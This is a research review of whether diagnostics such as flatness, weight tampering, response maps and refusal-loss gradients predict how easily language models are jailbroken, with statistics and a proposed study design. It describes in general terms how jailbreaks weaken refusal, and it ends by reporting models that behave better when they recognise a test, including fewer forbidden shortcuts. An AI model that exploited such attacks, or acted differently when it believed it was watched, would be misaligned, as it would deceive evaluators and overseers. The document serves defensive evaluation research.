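Prompts can change some of the activations involved in refusal. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed seven jailbreak methods and found that they move the activations of harmful prompts past a boundary beyond which the model is less sensitive to harm. Coalson and Hong found that all six jailbreak methods they tested weakened the main refusal direction, by up to 83%.

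Their redundant models also withstood jailbreaks much better, with the ASR falling from 28.4% to 1.6% on average across five models and the six methods. Part of this must come from the extra safety training, since a rival method that doesn't build in redundancy reached 2.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But on Gemma2-2B, training with all earlier directions removed gave one fifth the ASR of training with only the latest one removed. This is the best evidence here that how concentrated refusal is matters for jailbreaks as well as for edits to the network.

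One can't necessarily rank the robustness of ordinary models by how concentrated their refusals are. Gemma-2-9B looked like one of the most robust models in the removal tests. Removing 50 neurons had no effect on its refusal margin in Liu and colleagues' study, and no single direction that Lee and colleagues removed had a detectable effect on its refusals. Yet Coalson and Hong's jailbreaks succeeded against it an average of 47.5% of the time before it had any extra training, the highest rate among their five models.

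## Whether stability under weight changes protects against hostile prompts

A jailbreak changes the prompt, not the model's weights. A flat loss or a wide safety basin can therefore protect against jailbreaks only if a model that is stable under weight changes is also stable under changes to its input. This is true for a single linear layer, but theory establishes much less about a whole language model. The best evidence there comes from experiments that attack the same models through both their weights and their prompts.

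### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If the input changes by δ, the output changes by Wδ. One can get the same output from the original input by changing the weights instead, by

ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

because ΔW times x is then Wδ. As a fraction of the size of W, this change is never larger than δ is as a fraction of x.

For example, suppose a layer with weights (2, −1) computes the refusal margin from the input (3, 4). The margin is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Changing the input to (2, 4) reduces the margin to zero, and so does changing the weights to (1.76, −1.32). The input moved by 20% of its length and the weights by 18% of theirs. If no weight change of up to 20% could end the refusal, no input change of up to 20% could either.

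Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use a version of this argument in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* to explain why one might expect flat models to resist hostile inputs. The argument requires stability in every weight direction, because a hostile input may correspond to the worst direction. Researchers usually map a safety basin by adding random noise to the weights, which gives little information about that direction.

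In a deep network, a change in the input can still be rewritten exactly as a change in the first layer's weights, since the later layers receive the same numbers either way. To do this at a later layer, one has to know how large the change is when it reaches that layer, and the nonlinear layers in between can enlarge it. If each of 30 layers enlarges a relative change by 10%, a 1% change in the input becomes a 17% change at the end. A language model also uses the same weights at every token position, so a single weight change would have to reproduce the new prompt's effects at all positions together. That may take a much larger change than any one position needs.

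Prompts also consist of whole tokens, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to them. Many jailbreaks are large edits. Wrapping a request in a long story, for example, changes the number of tokens and most of the activations that follow. Even if a weight change with the same effect exists, it may lie far outside any flat region.

### The embedding theorem

Chen and colleagues apply the argument where a language model first turns tokens into numbers. The embedding layer is a table with one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Swapping one token for another in the prompt gives the same result as keeping the prompt and overwriting the old token's column with the new token's. The length of that weight change is the distance between the two embeddings. (If the token appears several times, the swap has to replace every occurrence, because they all use the same column.)

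This allows them to reuse their smoothing bound for weights, in which the guaranteed safety score falls as the weight change grows longer relative to the noise. For a set of token swaps, the length of the change is

D = √(Σ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the embeddings in swap i.

With the earlier figures for Qwen2.5-7B (smoothed safety of 0.9 and noise of 0.003 per weight), one swap at a distance of 0.001 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.83. A hundred such swaps raise D to 0.01 and lower the guarantee to 0.02. Chen and colleagues say that the distance is often small between versions of a word with and without a leading space, and between some punctuation marks and special tokens. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of swaps have such negligible effects. This is unavoidable, since a model that ignored most changes of wording could not give different answers to different questions.

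They call the analysis heuristic and point out that it considers only the first layer. It also does not cover prompts that greatly change the number of tokens, or that use random capitals to change how words are split into tokens. These exceptions include a large share of practical jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues also argue the converse, that a model which is fragile under weight changes must be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The embedding layer can produce any vector, so for every damaging change to its weights, some input has the same effect. But that input is generally a blend of many tokens, such as 0.3 of one word and −0.1 of another, which nobody can type. A model could therefore be easy to break by changing its weights even if no real prompt has the same effect. Their conclusion that larger models resist jailbreaks better is also inferred from the models' wider basins rather than from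 jailbreak tests.

### Flat regions where the model is wrong

Images suit the theory better than text because pixels can change by small amounts. Walter and colleagues studied image classifiers, using a measure called relative sharpness. It is the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights w, multiplied by ‖w‖² to deal with the rescaling problem. For the standard classification loss, they show that this equals

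κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the list of features that the last layer receives and pⱼ is the probability of class j.

The sum depends only on the model's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.18 if the model gives one class a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 if the probability is 0.999. The second prediction looks 90 times flatter if the weights and features have the same lengths. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a mistake looks as flat as a correct answer made with the same confidence. The same saturation makes refusal probability a misleading score.

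Walter and colleagues then prove that flatness does limit the damage from small input changes. If the input moves by δ, the features move by at most Lδ, where L is the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a change. The next step rewrites the change in the features as a change in the last layer's weights, and the curvature of the loss bounds the effect. At a minimum of the loss,

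rise in loss ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²) κ + (L⁶δ³ / 24r³) km

where r is the smallest length the features can have, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features.

Flattening the model shrinks only the first term of the bound, so even a perfectly flat model has a limited guaranteed radius, which can be tiny. With L = 10, r = 1, ten classes and 512 features, an input change of 0.01 makes the second term 213, while guessing at random among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Walter and colleagues offer the bound as an account of how flatness and robustness are related, not as a tight practical guarantee.

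Walter and colleagues tested four types of network on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To vary sharpness without retraining, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the networks more confident and therefore flatter. Under a weak attack, the loss of the flattest versions barely rose at first, then rose sharply at what they call a take-off point. Images with lower initial sharpness tended to have wider flat regions around them, but not wide enough to prevent misclassification.

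The scaling trick also shows that a model can become flatter without its decisions becoming harder to flip. Multiplying all the class scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so the boundary between classes does not move. Doubling the last-layer weights of the earlier Model A, which has a margin of 6 and a gradient norm of 3, would raise its margin to 12 and its gradient norm to 6. Relative sharpness would fall about a hundredfold, but the distance to a flip would still be 2.

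Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness as a stronger, ten-step attack altered the images. Sharpness peaked where the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They call the flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary the "Uncanny Valley".

A similar thing could happen with refusal. A model that complies with a jailbreak with 99.9% probability would have the same confidence term as one that refuses with 99.9% probability. Flatness at a plain harmful request also describes only inputs near that request, and a jailbreak may be far from it. The details may differ for refusal, however, because the experiments were all on images. Walter and colleagues also note that their reason for studying only the last layer does not hold for transformers, the type of network used in most language models, because attention can add curvature.

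Chen and colleagues accept that flatness protects only locally. They argue that this limitation matters less for fine-tuning, which tends to make small changes to the weights, than for an attacker who can search the whole landscape for a failure. If they are right, flatness is a more promising measure of resistance to fine-tuning than of resistance to jailbreaks.

### Flatness measured under attack

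Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found a strong link between flatness and robustness in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool its current version. They measured flatness by how much the robust loss, which is the loss on such images, rose when they changed the weights.

The average-case test moved each layer's weights in random directions by up to half the length of the layer's weight vector. The worst-case test searched within a much smaller radius for the most damaging weight change. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case rise in loss and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. The table gives averages for three groups of training methods, sorted by their error on attacked test images.

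| Group | Error under attack | Average-case rise in loss | Worst-case rise in loss | Error under attack with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 54.3% | 0.40 | 2.00 | 53.6% |
| Average | 58.7% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 56.0% |
| Poor | 61.0% | 1.21 | 4.67 | 54.4% |

The last column gives the error when the researchers kept the best version of each network from partway through training. With those versions, the poor group did almost as well as the good one. Much of the difference therefore came from overfitting late in training, when the networks became sharper and grew more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones. Flatness tracked overfitting well, but that is a narrower finding than a general link between flat networks and safe ones.

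This result is compatible with the later one because the two papers measure the flatness of different losses. Walter and colleagues measured curvature at individual images, including images where an attack had already succeeded. Stutz and colleagues searched for hostile images first and measured the flatness of the resulting loss, so their measure already includes information about attacks. They warn that the flatness of the ordinary loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness either. Rescaling one network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 in one case and to 7,936 in another, without affecting the network's robustness.

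An equivalent test for language models would search for new jailbreaks against every perturbed copy of the model. Stutz and colleagues recomputed their hostile images for each copy because old ones would have made the attacks look too weak. Reusing old jailbreak prompts would cause the same problem, since they often fail once the weights change. Searching again for each copy would take far more computation than reusing old prompts. It would also require a good jailbreak method from the start, so the test could not replace one.

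### Predicting prompt attacks by tampering with the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly on language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Their main experiment studied suppressed knowledge rather than refusal. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B and saved eight versions from each training run, which made 65 models with the addition of one publicly released model.

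They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering changed the embeddings or activations. The other four changed the weights, by pruning (removing the 15% of weights that a simple score ranked least important), by fine-tuning on harmless general text, or by two forms of fine-tuning on biology papers. They measured how much each attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. The developers had not trained the models against these prompt attacks, so Che and colleagues treated them as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

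The success of pruning, harmless fine-tuning and changes to the embeddings or activations correlated with the success of the prompt attacks. OwnYourAI, a website that summarises the paper, gives correlations of 0.87 for pruning, 0.84 for harmless fine-tuning, 0.66 for activations and 0.58 for embeddings, but −0.16 for the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks. According to the same summary, pruning was stronger than only 20% of the prompt attacks. Pruning recovered little knowledge, but it recovered more from models that were more vulnerable to prompts.

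The better of the two forms of fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it gave a conservative estimate of the worst that a prompt could do. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) recommends that evaluators use fine-tuning for this purpose and pruning as a proxy for unknown prompt attacks.

A conservative estimate can still rank models badly. The next table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each unlearning method. Random guessing would score 25%.

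| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

RR looks more fragile than RMU under tampering, which raised RR's accuracy by 40 points and RMU's by 31. The order reverses under prompt attacks, which raised RR's accuracy by 2 points and RMU's by 8. TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, was the only method that held up well against tampering, but the model it produced had trouble writing fluent text.

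Che and colleagues have good evidence that the models' knowledge of biology was still in the weights before fine-tuning, even though prompt attacks mostly failed to recover it. A single training step on 64 texts about non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and 64 texts are too few to teach the models that much again.

The UK AI Security Institute supplied a stricter test, a prompt attack kept secret from most of the paper's authors. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted the attack's success, but the correlations were weaker. Fine-tuning on biology did at least as well as the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models.

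Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering attacks help an evaluator who already has some prompt attacks. They used regressions to predict the success of the best prompt attack from the results of other attacks, and tested each regression on an unlearning method left out when fitting it. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed, which raises the share of variation explained from 59% to 69%. Tampering attacks did not consistently help to predict the average success of prompt attacks, perhaps because the prompt attacks already gave such similar results, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.78 to 0.97.

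The effective sample is also smaller than 65, because all the models come from Llama-3-8B and 64 of them are successive versions from eight training runs. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

### The same test on refusal

For refusal, Che and colleagues tested only nine models, all either Llama-3-8B or fine-tuned versions of it. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of the five standard prompt attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

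Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model that complied with everything. But fine-tuning did not give a reliable upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also tried Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The success of tampering correlated well with Cascade's, but tampering usually did not beat it. A model that survives a short fine-tuning attack could therefore still fail against a determined person with a series of prompts.

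The results for knowledge might not carry over to refusal. Unlearning has to keep a model's knowledge hidden, and pruning can test how well it does so by damaging the weights indiscriminately. A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge and only has to withhold it. Jailbreaks target this refusal behaviour, which pruning may leave intact.

More models would help settle the matter, and about 25 independent ones would be enough for a correlation of 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. *TamperBench* (2026) could make such a study easier because it runs a standard set of weight and embedding attacks on any open model with a single script. The study would still need to include models from several families and run strong prompt attacks on the same models.

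## Testing which diagnostic predicts jailbreaks

A diagnostic could rank models, so that a developer knows which of several versions is safest, or it could flag the prompts most likely to jailbreak a particular model. It may do one well and fail at the other. For example, if jailbreak prompts had steeper refusal margins than ordinary prompts in every model, steepness would be a good way to flag them, but the model with the steepest margins overall could still be the hardest to jailbreak. Testing how well a diagnostic ranks models therefore requires many models, while testing how well it flags prompts requires many prompts for each model.

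### Requirements for a fair test

Researchers should fix all of the diagnostic's settings and compute it before they run any attacks. Most diagnostics have several settings to choose, such as the layer, the size of the perturbation and the set of harmful requests. Someone who tries many combinations after seeing the attack results will probably find one that fits those results.

The attacks should include types that were not used to develop the diagnostic, and every model should face the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared eight attacks on three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of them. Success also depends on an attack's settings, so *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes adding the share of requests that succeed under at least one of the settings tried.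 That share is closer to what a measure of brittleness should predict, because a refusal has failed even if only one setting defeats it.

People should check the judge's labels. In "Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks", attacks that used languages with little training data had a 96.0% success rate when judged by a phrase check but 2.7% when judged by Qwen3. One likely reason is that a list of English refusal phrases can't detect a refusal in another language. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes two checks on an automated judge. One compares its attack success rate (ASR) with the ASR from human labels, and the other measures agreement on individual responses. The main risk is that the judge's error differs between models, because an error of equal size for every model would not change their order.

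The diagnostic also has to improve on what evaluators already know, such as a model's size, its developer and how often it refuses plain harmful requests. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied two models that can stop computing early, each at four possible depths. In both models, ranking the depths by how much progress an automated attack made gave the same order as ranking them by attack success rate. But both rankings also followed the order of depth, so counting the layers would have predicted the success-rate ranking equally well.

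### The arithmetic of small samples

As with VISAGE's test, a useless score puts two models in the right order half the time. Four models have 24 possible orders, so a useless score ranks them perfectly once in 24 tries. That chance is just below the usual 5% threshold, but it applies only when a single score is tested. The chance that at least one score ranks all four models perfectly is 19% with five unrelated useless scores and 57% with 20.

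For larger samples, one can use the correlation between the diagnostic and the ASR. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the 5% level, a study needs about

n ≈ 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r)]²

models. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is about the same whatever their size. For r = 0.5 it gives 0.549, so n is about 29. A study of five diagnostics should use a stricter threshold of 1% for each, which raises the number needed.

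| True correlation with ASR | Models needed, one diagnostic | Models needed, five diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 47 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 19 |

With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is just large enough to be statistically significant. But if the true correlation is 0.4, about half of all samples of that size would show a smaller one and miss significance, so detecting it reliably takes more models.

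It takes many more models to show that one diagnostic is better than another. Suppose two diagnostics have true correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the attack success rate (ASR), and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Telling them apart with 80% power takes about 160 models. If their correlations with the ASR are 0.6 and 0.2, about 40 models are enough.

These figures assume the models are independent, but many open models are versions of one another. Suppose a study includes five models from each family, and differences between families account for 70% of the variance in both the diagnostic and the ASR. If the two are unrelated, the variance of their estimated correlation is about 3 times as large as it would be with independent models (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.96), so 100 such models provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

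### Differences between training runs

Models can differ in vulnerability even with the same developer, size, data and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of every model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models.

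They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the non-refusal rates agreed across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The prompts that break a model therefore depend much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Even models from repeated runs with the same seed differed in their weaknesses, with a correlation of only 0.844 on one set of data. A diagnostic based only on the training data would give the same score to models that fail on noticeably different prompts, while one that uses the finished weights could in principle tell them apart.

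The data mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model trained on each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Anyone who wants to show that a training method makes models less brittle should therefore train several models with each method.

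The choice of attack adds more noise. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs that shared only their data.

Chang and colleagues estimated average vulnerability at 52.8% using an automated judge, but an audit of the judge's labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. To check that the judge had not created the main result, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models that shared only their data, but the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.156.

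### Predicting success rates from a few responses

The test that comes closest to meeting these requirements is in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), and its method needs neither weights nor gradients. Helm, Liu and Yang collected responses from 82 models by 24 providers to 2,622 prompts, about a tenth of them harmless. They used 79 of the models for prediction, leaving out three with incomplete responses.

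The method relies on models that respond alike also being alike in how often they fail. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models i and j is

D = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ / √m

where μᵢ holds model i's average embeddings for m prompts. A standard technique then places the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. To predict a new model's ASR, one sends it the m prompts, finds its place on the map and uses the known ASRs of the other models.

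Helm and colleagues split the 79 models at random 200 times, each time using 50 to fit the method and 29 to test it. One task was to find the most susceptible quarter of models. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. A random ranking gets an area of about 0.25, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

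With 50 prompts, the map alone scored 0.87. Combining it with a count of how many of those prompts succeeded raised the score to 0.94, with 98% fewer prompts than the full evaluation. The count received 84% of the weight in the combination, so the combined method mostly measures how often attacks on the model succeed.

The map helped more when there were few prompts. With five prompts, it scored 0.67 and the count scored 0.59. If a model's true ASR is 50%, a count from five prompts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 prompts.

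An even simpler method did better than the map alone at predicting ASRs from ten prompts on. The Rasch model, which comes from the theory of educational tests, gives each prompt a strength and each model a resistance:

log-odds of success = strength of the prompt − resistance of the model

It uses only yes/no verdicts, not the content of the responses. Combining the Rasch model, the map and the count gave the lowest error of any method that used prompts. With five prompts, the average error was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

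A map based on harmless prompts predicted ASRs about as well as one based on a typical category of harmful prompts. Part of the reason may be that models from one developer share both a style and a safety training method. These similarities can't explain all of the method's success, because with five or more prompts, the map and the count together predicted ASRs better than the average ASR of the developer's other models did.

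Helm and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) with two judges, a phrase check and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The two judges' ASRs had a correlation of 0.86 across models, but the average was 51.3% with the phrase check and 22.6% with GPT-4o-mini. They compared the judges only with each other, so the study doesn't show which was closer to a person's view.

The main test also did not hold out any types of attack, since the prompts used for prediction came from the same collection as those used to measure the ASR. A separate test used one category of prompts to predict ASRs in the others, with smaller errors than guessing the average. But all the prompts were fixed single messages, so these tests don't measure resistance to someone who adapts to a model's answers. Random splits can also put closely related models, such as the three versions of GPT-4o, in both the training and test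 sets. Holding out all of a developer's models would have been a harder test.

In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues gave one small model, Gemma-3-4B, 100 different system prompts, and the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Any diagnostic computed from the weights alone would give all 100 versions the same score. A diagnostic therefore has to use the system prompt that the model will have in deployment.

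With only ten prompts, the combination of map and count scored 0.84 at finding the most susceptible quarter of the 79 models, which sets a high baseline. A diagnostic that needs gradients and hours of computation should beat this score or predict failures that a small sample of prompts would miss.

### Changing the facts of a scenario

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* measures another kind of brittleness without access to weights. In one scenario, a background process is writing heavily to a company's file server, and the cautious choice is to log it and wait for human review. An update then reveals that the process is encrypting the files, which makes waiting the harmful choice. The brittleness rate is the share of originally correct choices that a model keeps after such an update.

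The average rate for 12 models was 32.4% over 351 safety scenarios, compared with 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions, and every model was more brittle on safety. Misunderstanding was usually not the cause, because three of the models, when asked directly, correctly predicted the harmful consequence in 84.7% of the cases where they had kept their original choice.

The study did not test jailbreaks, and its measure could be misleading about them. Many jailbreaks supply false context, such as a claim that someone has authorised the request. A model that ignores new information would look brittle in these scenarios but might be harder to fool. In a test of seven models, stating that the update was unverified raised the average rate from 25.0% to 44.4%, and from 17.2% to 78.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the measured brittleness may therefore be justified distrust of text in a prompt.

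Six of the 12 models are also in Helm and colleagues' collection, so one could compare their brittleness rates with their attack success rates. But with six models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant.

### Flagging individual prompts

Researchers have used sensitivity to flag individual inputs since before chatbots were common. *Geometry matters* (2020) measured how sensitive three small text classifiers were to changes in each of 1,000 reviews, using the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. The eigenvalue's correlation with how often swapping words changed the classification was 0.30 to 0.38, so it accounted for at most about 14% of the variation.

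Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, applied a similar idea to jailbreaks. They define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

φ(x) = 1 − P(refusal | x)

and estimate it from ten sampled responses. They noticed that this loss tends to be lower and steeper for malicious prompts than for harmless ones. Their method first rejects any prompt with a loss below 0.5, since the model would usually refuse it anyway. For the rest, it shifts the prompt's embeddings in ten small random directions, samples ten more responses for each, and estimates the length of the gradient from the changes in φ. It rejects the prompt if the gradient is too long. The whole procedure takes up to 110 responses per prompt.

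Hu and colleagues tested the method on two models with six types of jailbreak. They set the threshold so that the method would reject no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

| | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks rejected, first step only | 69.8% | 29.6% |
| Jailbreaks rejected, both steps | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts rejected, first step only | 1.2% | 0.8% |
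| Harmless prompts rejected, both steps | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The gradient added information. With a stricter threshold, about half the improvement remained, while the rejection rate for harmless prompts hardly changed. When Hu and colleagues adapted three of the attacks to the defence, the rejection rate for one attack on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. In the other five cases, it fell by about five percentage points at most.

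The method may miss the most effective jailbreaks because φ saturates, as the refusal probability does. If the model complies in all 110 responses, the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the prompt passes both steps. The method does detect jailbreaks near the boundary between refusing and complying.

Jailbreaks are also rare in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the rates for LLaMA-2 imply that only about 4% of the rejected prompts would be jailbreaks. The test also covered only two models, which is too few to show whether a model with steeper refusal losses is easier to jailbreak.

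Later work has looked for signs of jailbreaks inside the network. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts cause small, localised deviations in a model's activations. Its defence uses these deviations to decide where to intervene while the model is responding. The paper acknowledges that attacks that act across many layers may escape this defence.

Any method for flagging prompts should also beat the simple alternative of checking how often the same prompt has worked on other models. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.779 between models that shared neither data nor a pretraining run, which suggests that this check would be a strong predictor, at least for small models with the same safety training. It would not help with a prompt that nobody has tried before.

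### Results so far

The table sets out what researchers have tested each diagnostic against. In many cases the outcome was something other than jailbreaks.

| Diagnostic | Study | Outcome tested | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Li and colleagues | Finding harmful training examples | 2 | No better than chance for Llama when 8% of the data was harmful |
| Gradient length of training examples | Bach and colleagues | ASR after fine-tuning on selected examples | 2 | Examples with the longest gradients did the most damage |
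| FI | Dai and colleagues | Accuracy after perturbation | Up to 5 per test | Usually slightly better than the gradient norm on inputs |
| VISAGE | Peng and colleagues | ASR after harmful fine-tuning | 2 | Right order, but the original ASR gave the same order |
| Sharpness of refusal | Guo and colleagues | ASR after harmless fine-tuning | 2, plus versions with extra safety training | Much flatter models still lost their refusals |
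| FFN/Skip ratio | Liu and colleagues | Loss of refusal margin after removing neurons | 13 | 81% of variation explained, but only about a tenth among six of the models |
| Geometric Fragility Score | Lee and colleagues | Compliance after harmless fine-tuning | 5 | The most resistant model had the lowest score |
| Pruning | Che and colleagues | Prompt attacks on suppressed knowledge | 65, from one base model | Correlation of 0.87 |
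| Weight and activation tampering | Che and colleagues | Jailbreaks of refusal | 9 | No clear correlation with five standard attacks |
| Progress of an automated attack | *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* | ASR at four depths | 2 | Right order, but depth gave the same order |
| Brittleness after a change of facts | *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* | None | 12 | Weak relation to ordinary accuracy |
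| Gradient of the refusal loss | Hu and colleagues | Flagging jailbreak prompts | 2 | Rejected 88% and 74% of jailbreaks |
| Map of responses | Helm and colleagues | Finding the most susceptible quarter of models | 79 | 0.87 alone, 0.94 with a count of successes |

No published study appears to compare influence functions, FI and sharpness as predictors of jailbreak success on the same models. The strongest result for ranking models comes from Helm and colleagues, whose method uses no perturbation.

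### A head-to-head study

The easiest place to start would be Chang and colleagues' 150 models. The weights and the judge's labels for each prompt are public, so researchers would only need to compute the diagnostics. The models all have the same size, architecture and safety training, so these could not explain the differences between them. The training data are public too, so researchers could also calculate influence functions.

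The 150 models come from 75 pretraining runs. Researchers could average the two versions from each run, then compare runs only with others on the same data. This would give them 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.38. Because the attack results already exist, they would have to publish their settings and predictions before looking at those results.

These models differ little in vulnerability, which limits their use for testing diagnostics. Average vulnerability has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points across datasets, and a single model typically differs from the average for its dataset by another 3.4. A diagnostic could fail to detect such small differences and still separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one. The models are also far smaller than those most people use.

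A second stage should therefore use larger open models from many developers. A reasonable target is 90 models, with three differently aligned versions from each of 30 pretraining runs. If differences between runs account for 70% of the variance in both the diagnostic and the ASR, the 90 models are equivalent to about 45 independent ones. That is enough to test five diagnostics for a correlation of 0.5, or to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.2, but not nearly enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.3.

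The five diagnostics could be how far the activations must move to flip the behaviour, FI with a metric taken from ordinary prompts, the worst-case sharpness of the refusal loss, VISAGE, and the margin lost after removing the 50 most important neurons. Influence functions would have to stay in the first stage because few developers publish their alignment data.

The researchers should run at least six types of attack on every model, with several settings for each type and the same number of attempts per model. Some attacks should adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The researchers should choose all settings without using two of the attack types. People who don't know which model produced a response should label about 50 responses from each model, or 4,500 in all, to check whether the judge is harsher on some models than on others.

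A baseline regression would predict the log-odds of each model's ASR from its size, its refusal rate on plain requests, its average refusal margin and the number of successes in ten attack prompts. The margin belongs in the baseline because several diagnostics partly measure confidence. A second regression would add one diagnostic. The researchers would fit both regressions to the models from all developers but one, predict the ASRs of the remaining developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. A diagnostic would pass if adding it reduced the prediction error by more than chance would explain. The researchers should estimate the effect of chance by resampling whole pretraining runs instead of single models.

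Researchers could use the same data to test whether a diagnostic can flag successful jailbreak prompts. Within each model, they could measure how well it separates the prompts that succeed from those that fail, and whether it predicts success better than the prompts' success rates against the other models.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed study may measure only how models behave in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that recognises a test can make monitoring even harder by behaving differently during the test.

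cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But Anthropic published little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour look better or worse.

Another experiment, on cheating at tasks rather than jailbreaks, shows that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task saying it was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

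If a model refuses more firmly when a prompt looks like a test, its refusal margin will be larger and its ASR lower than in ordinary use. The two measures could then agree in the study even if the diagnostic doesn't predict what happens after release. To check for this, researchers could repeat some of the attacks with a sentence stating that the prompt is a test, and again with the requests rewritten to resemble ordinary use. A diagnostic that predicts ASR in only one of these versions should not count as a measure of the model's general resistance to jailbreaks.
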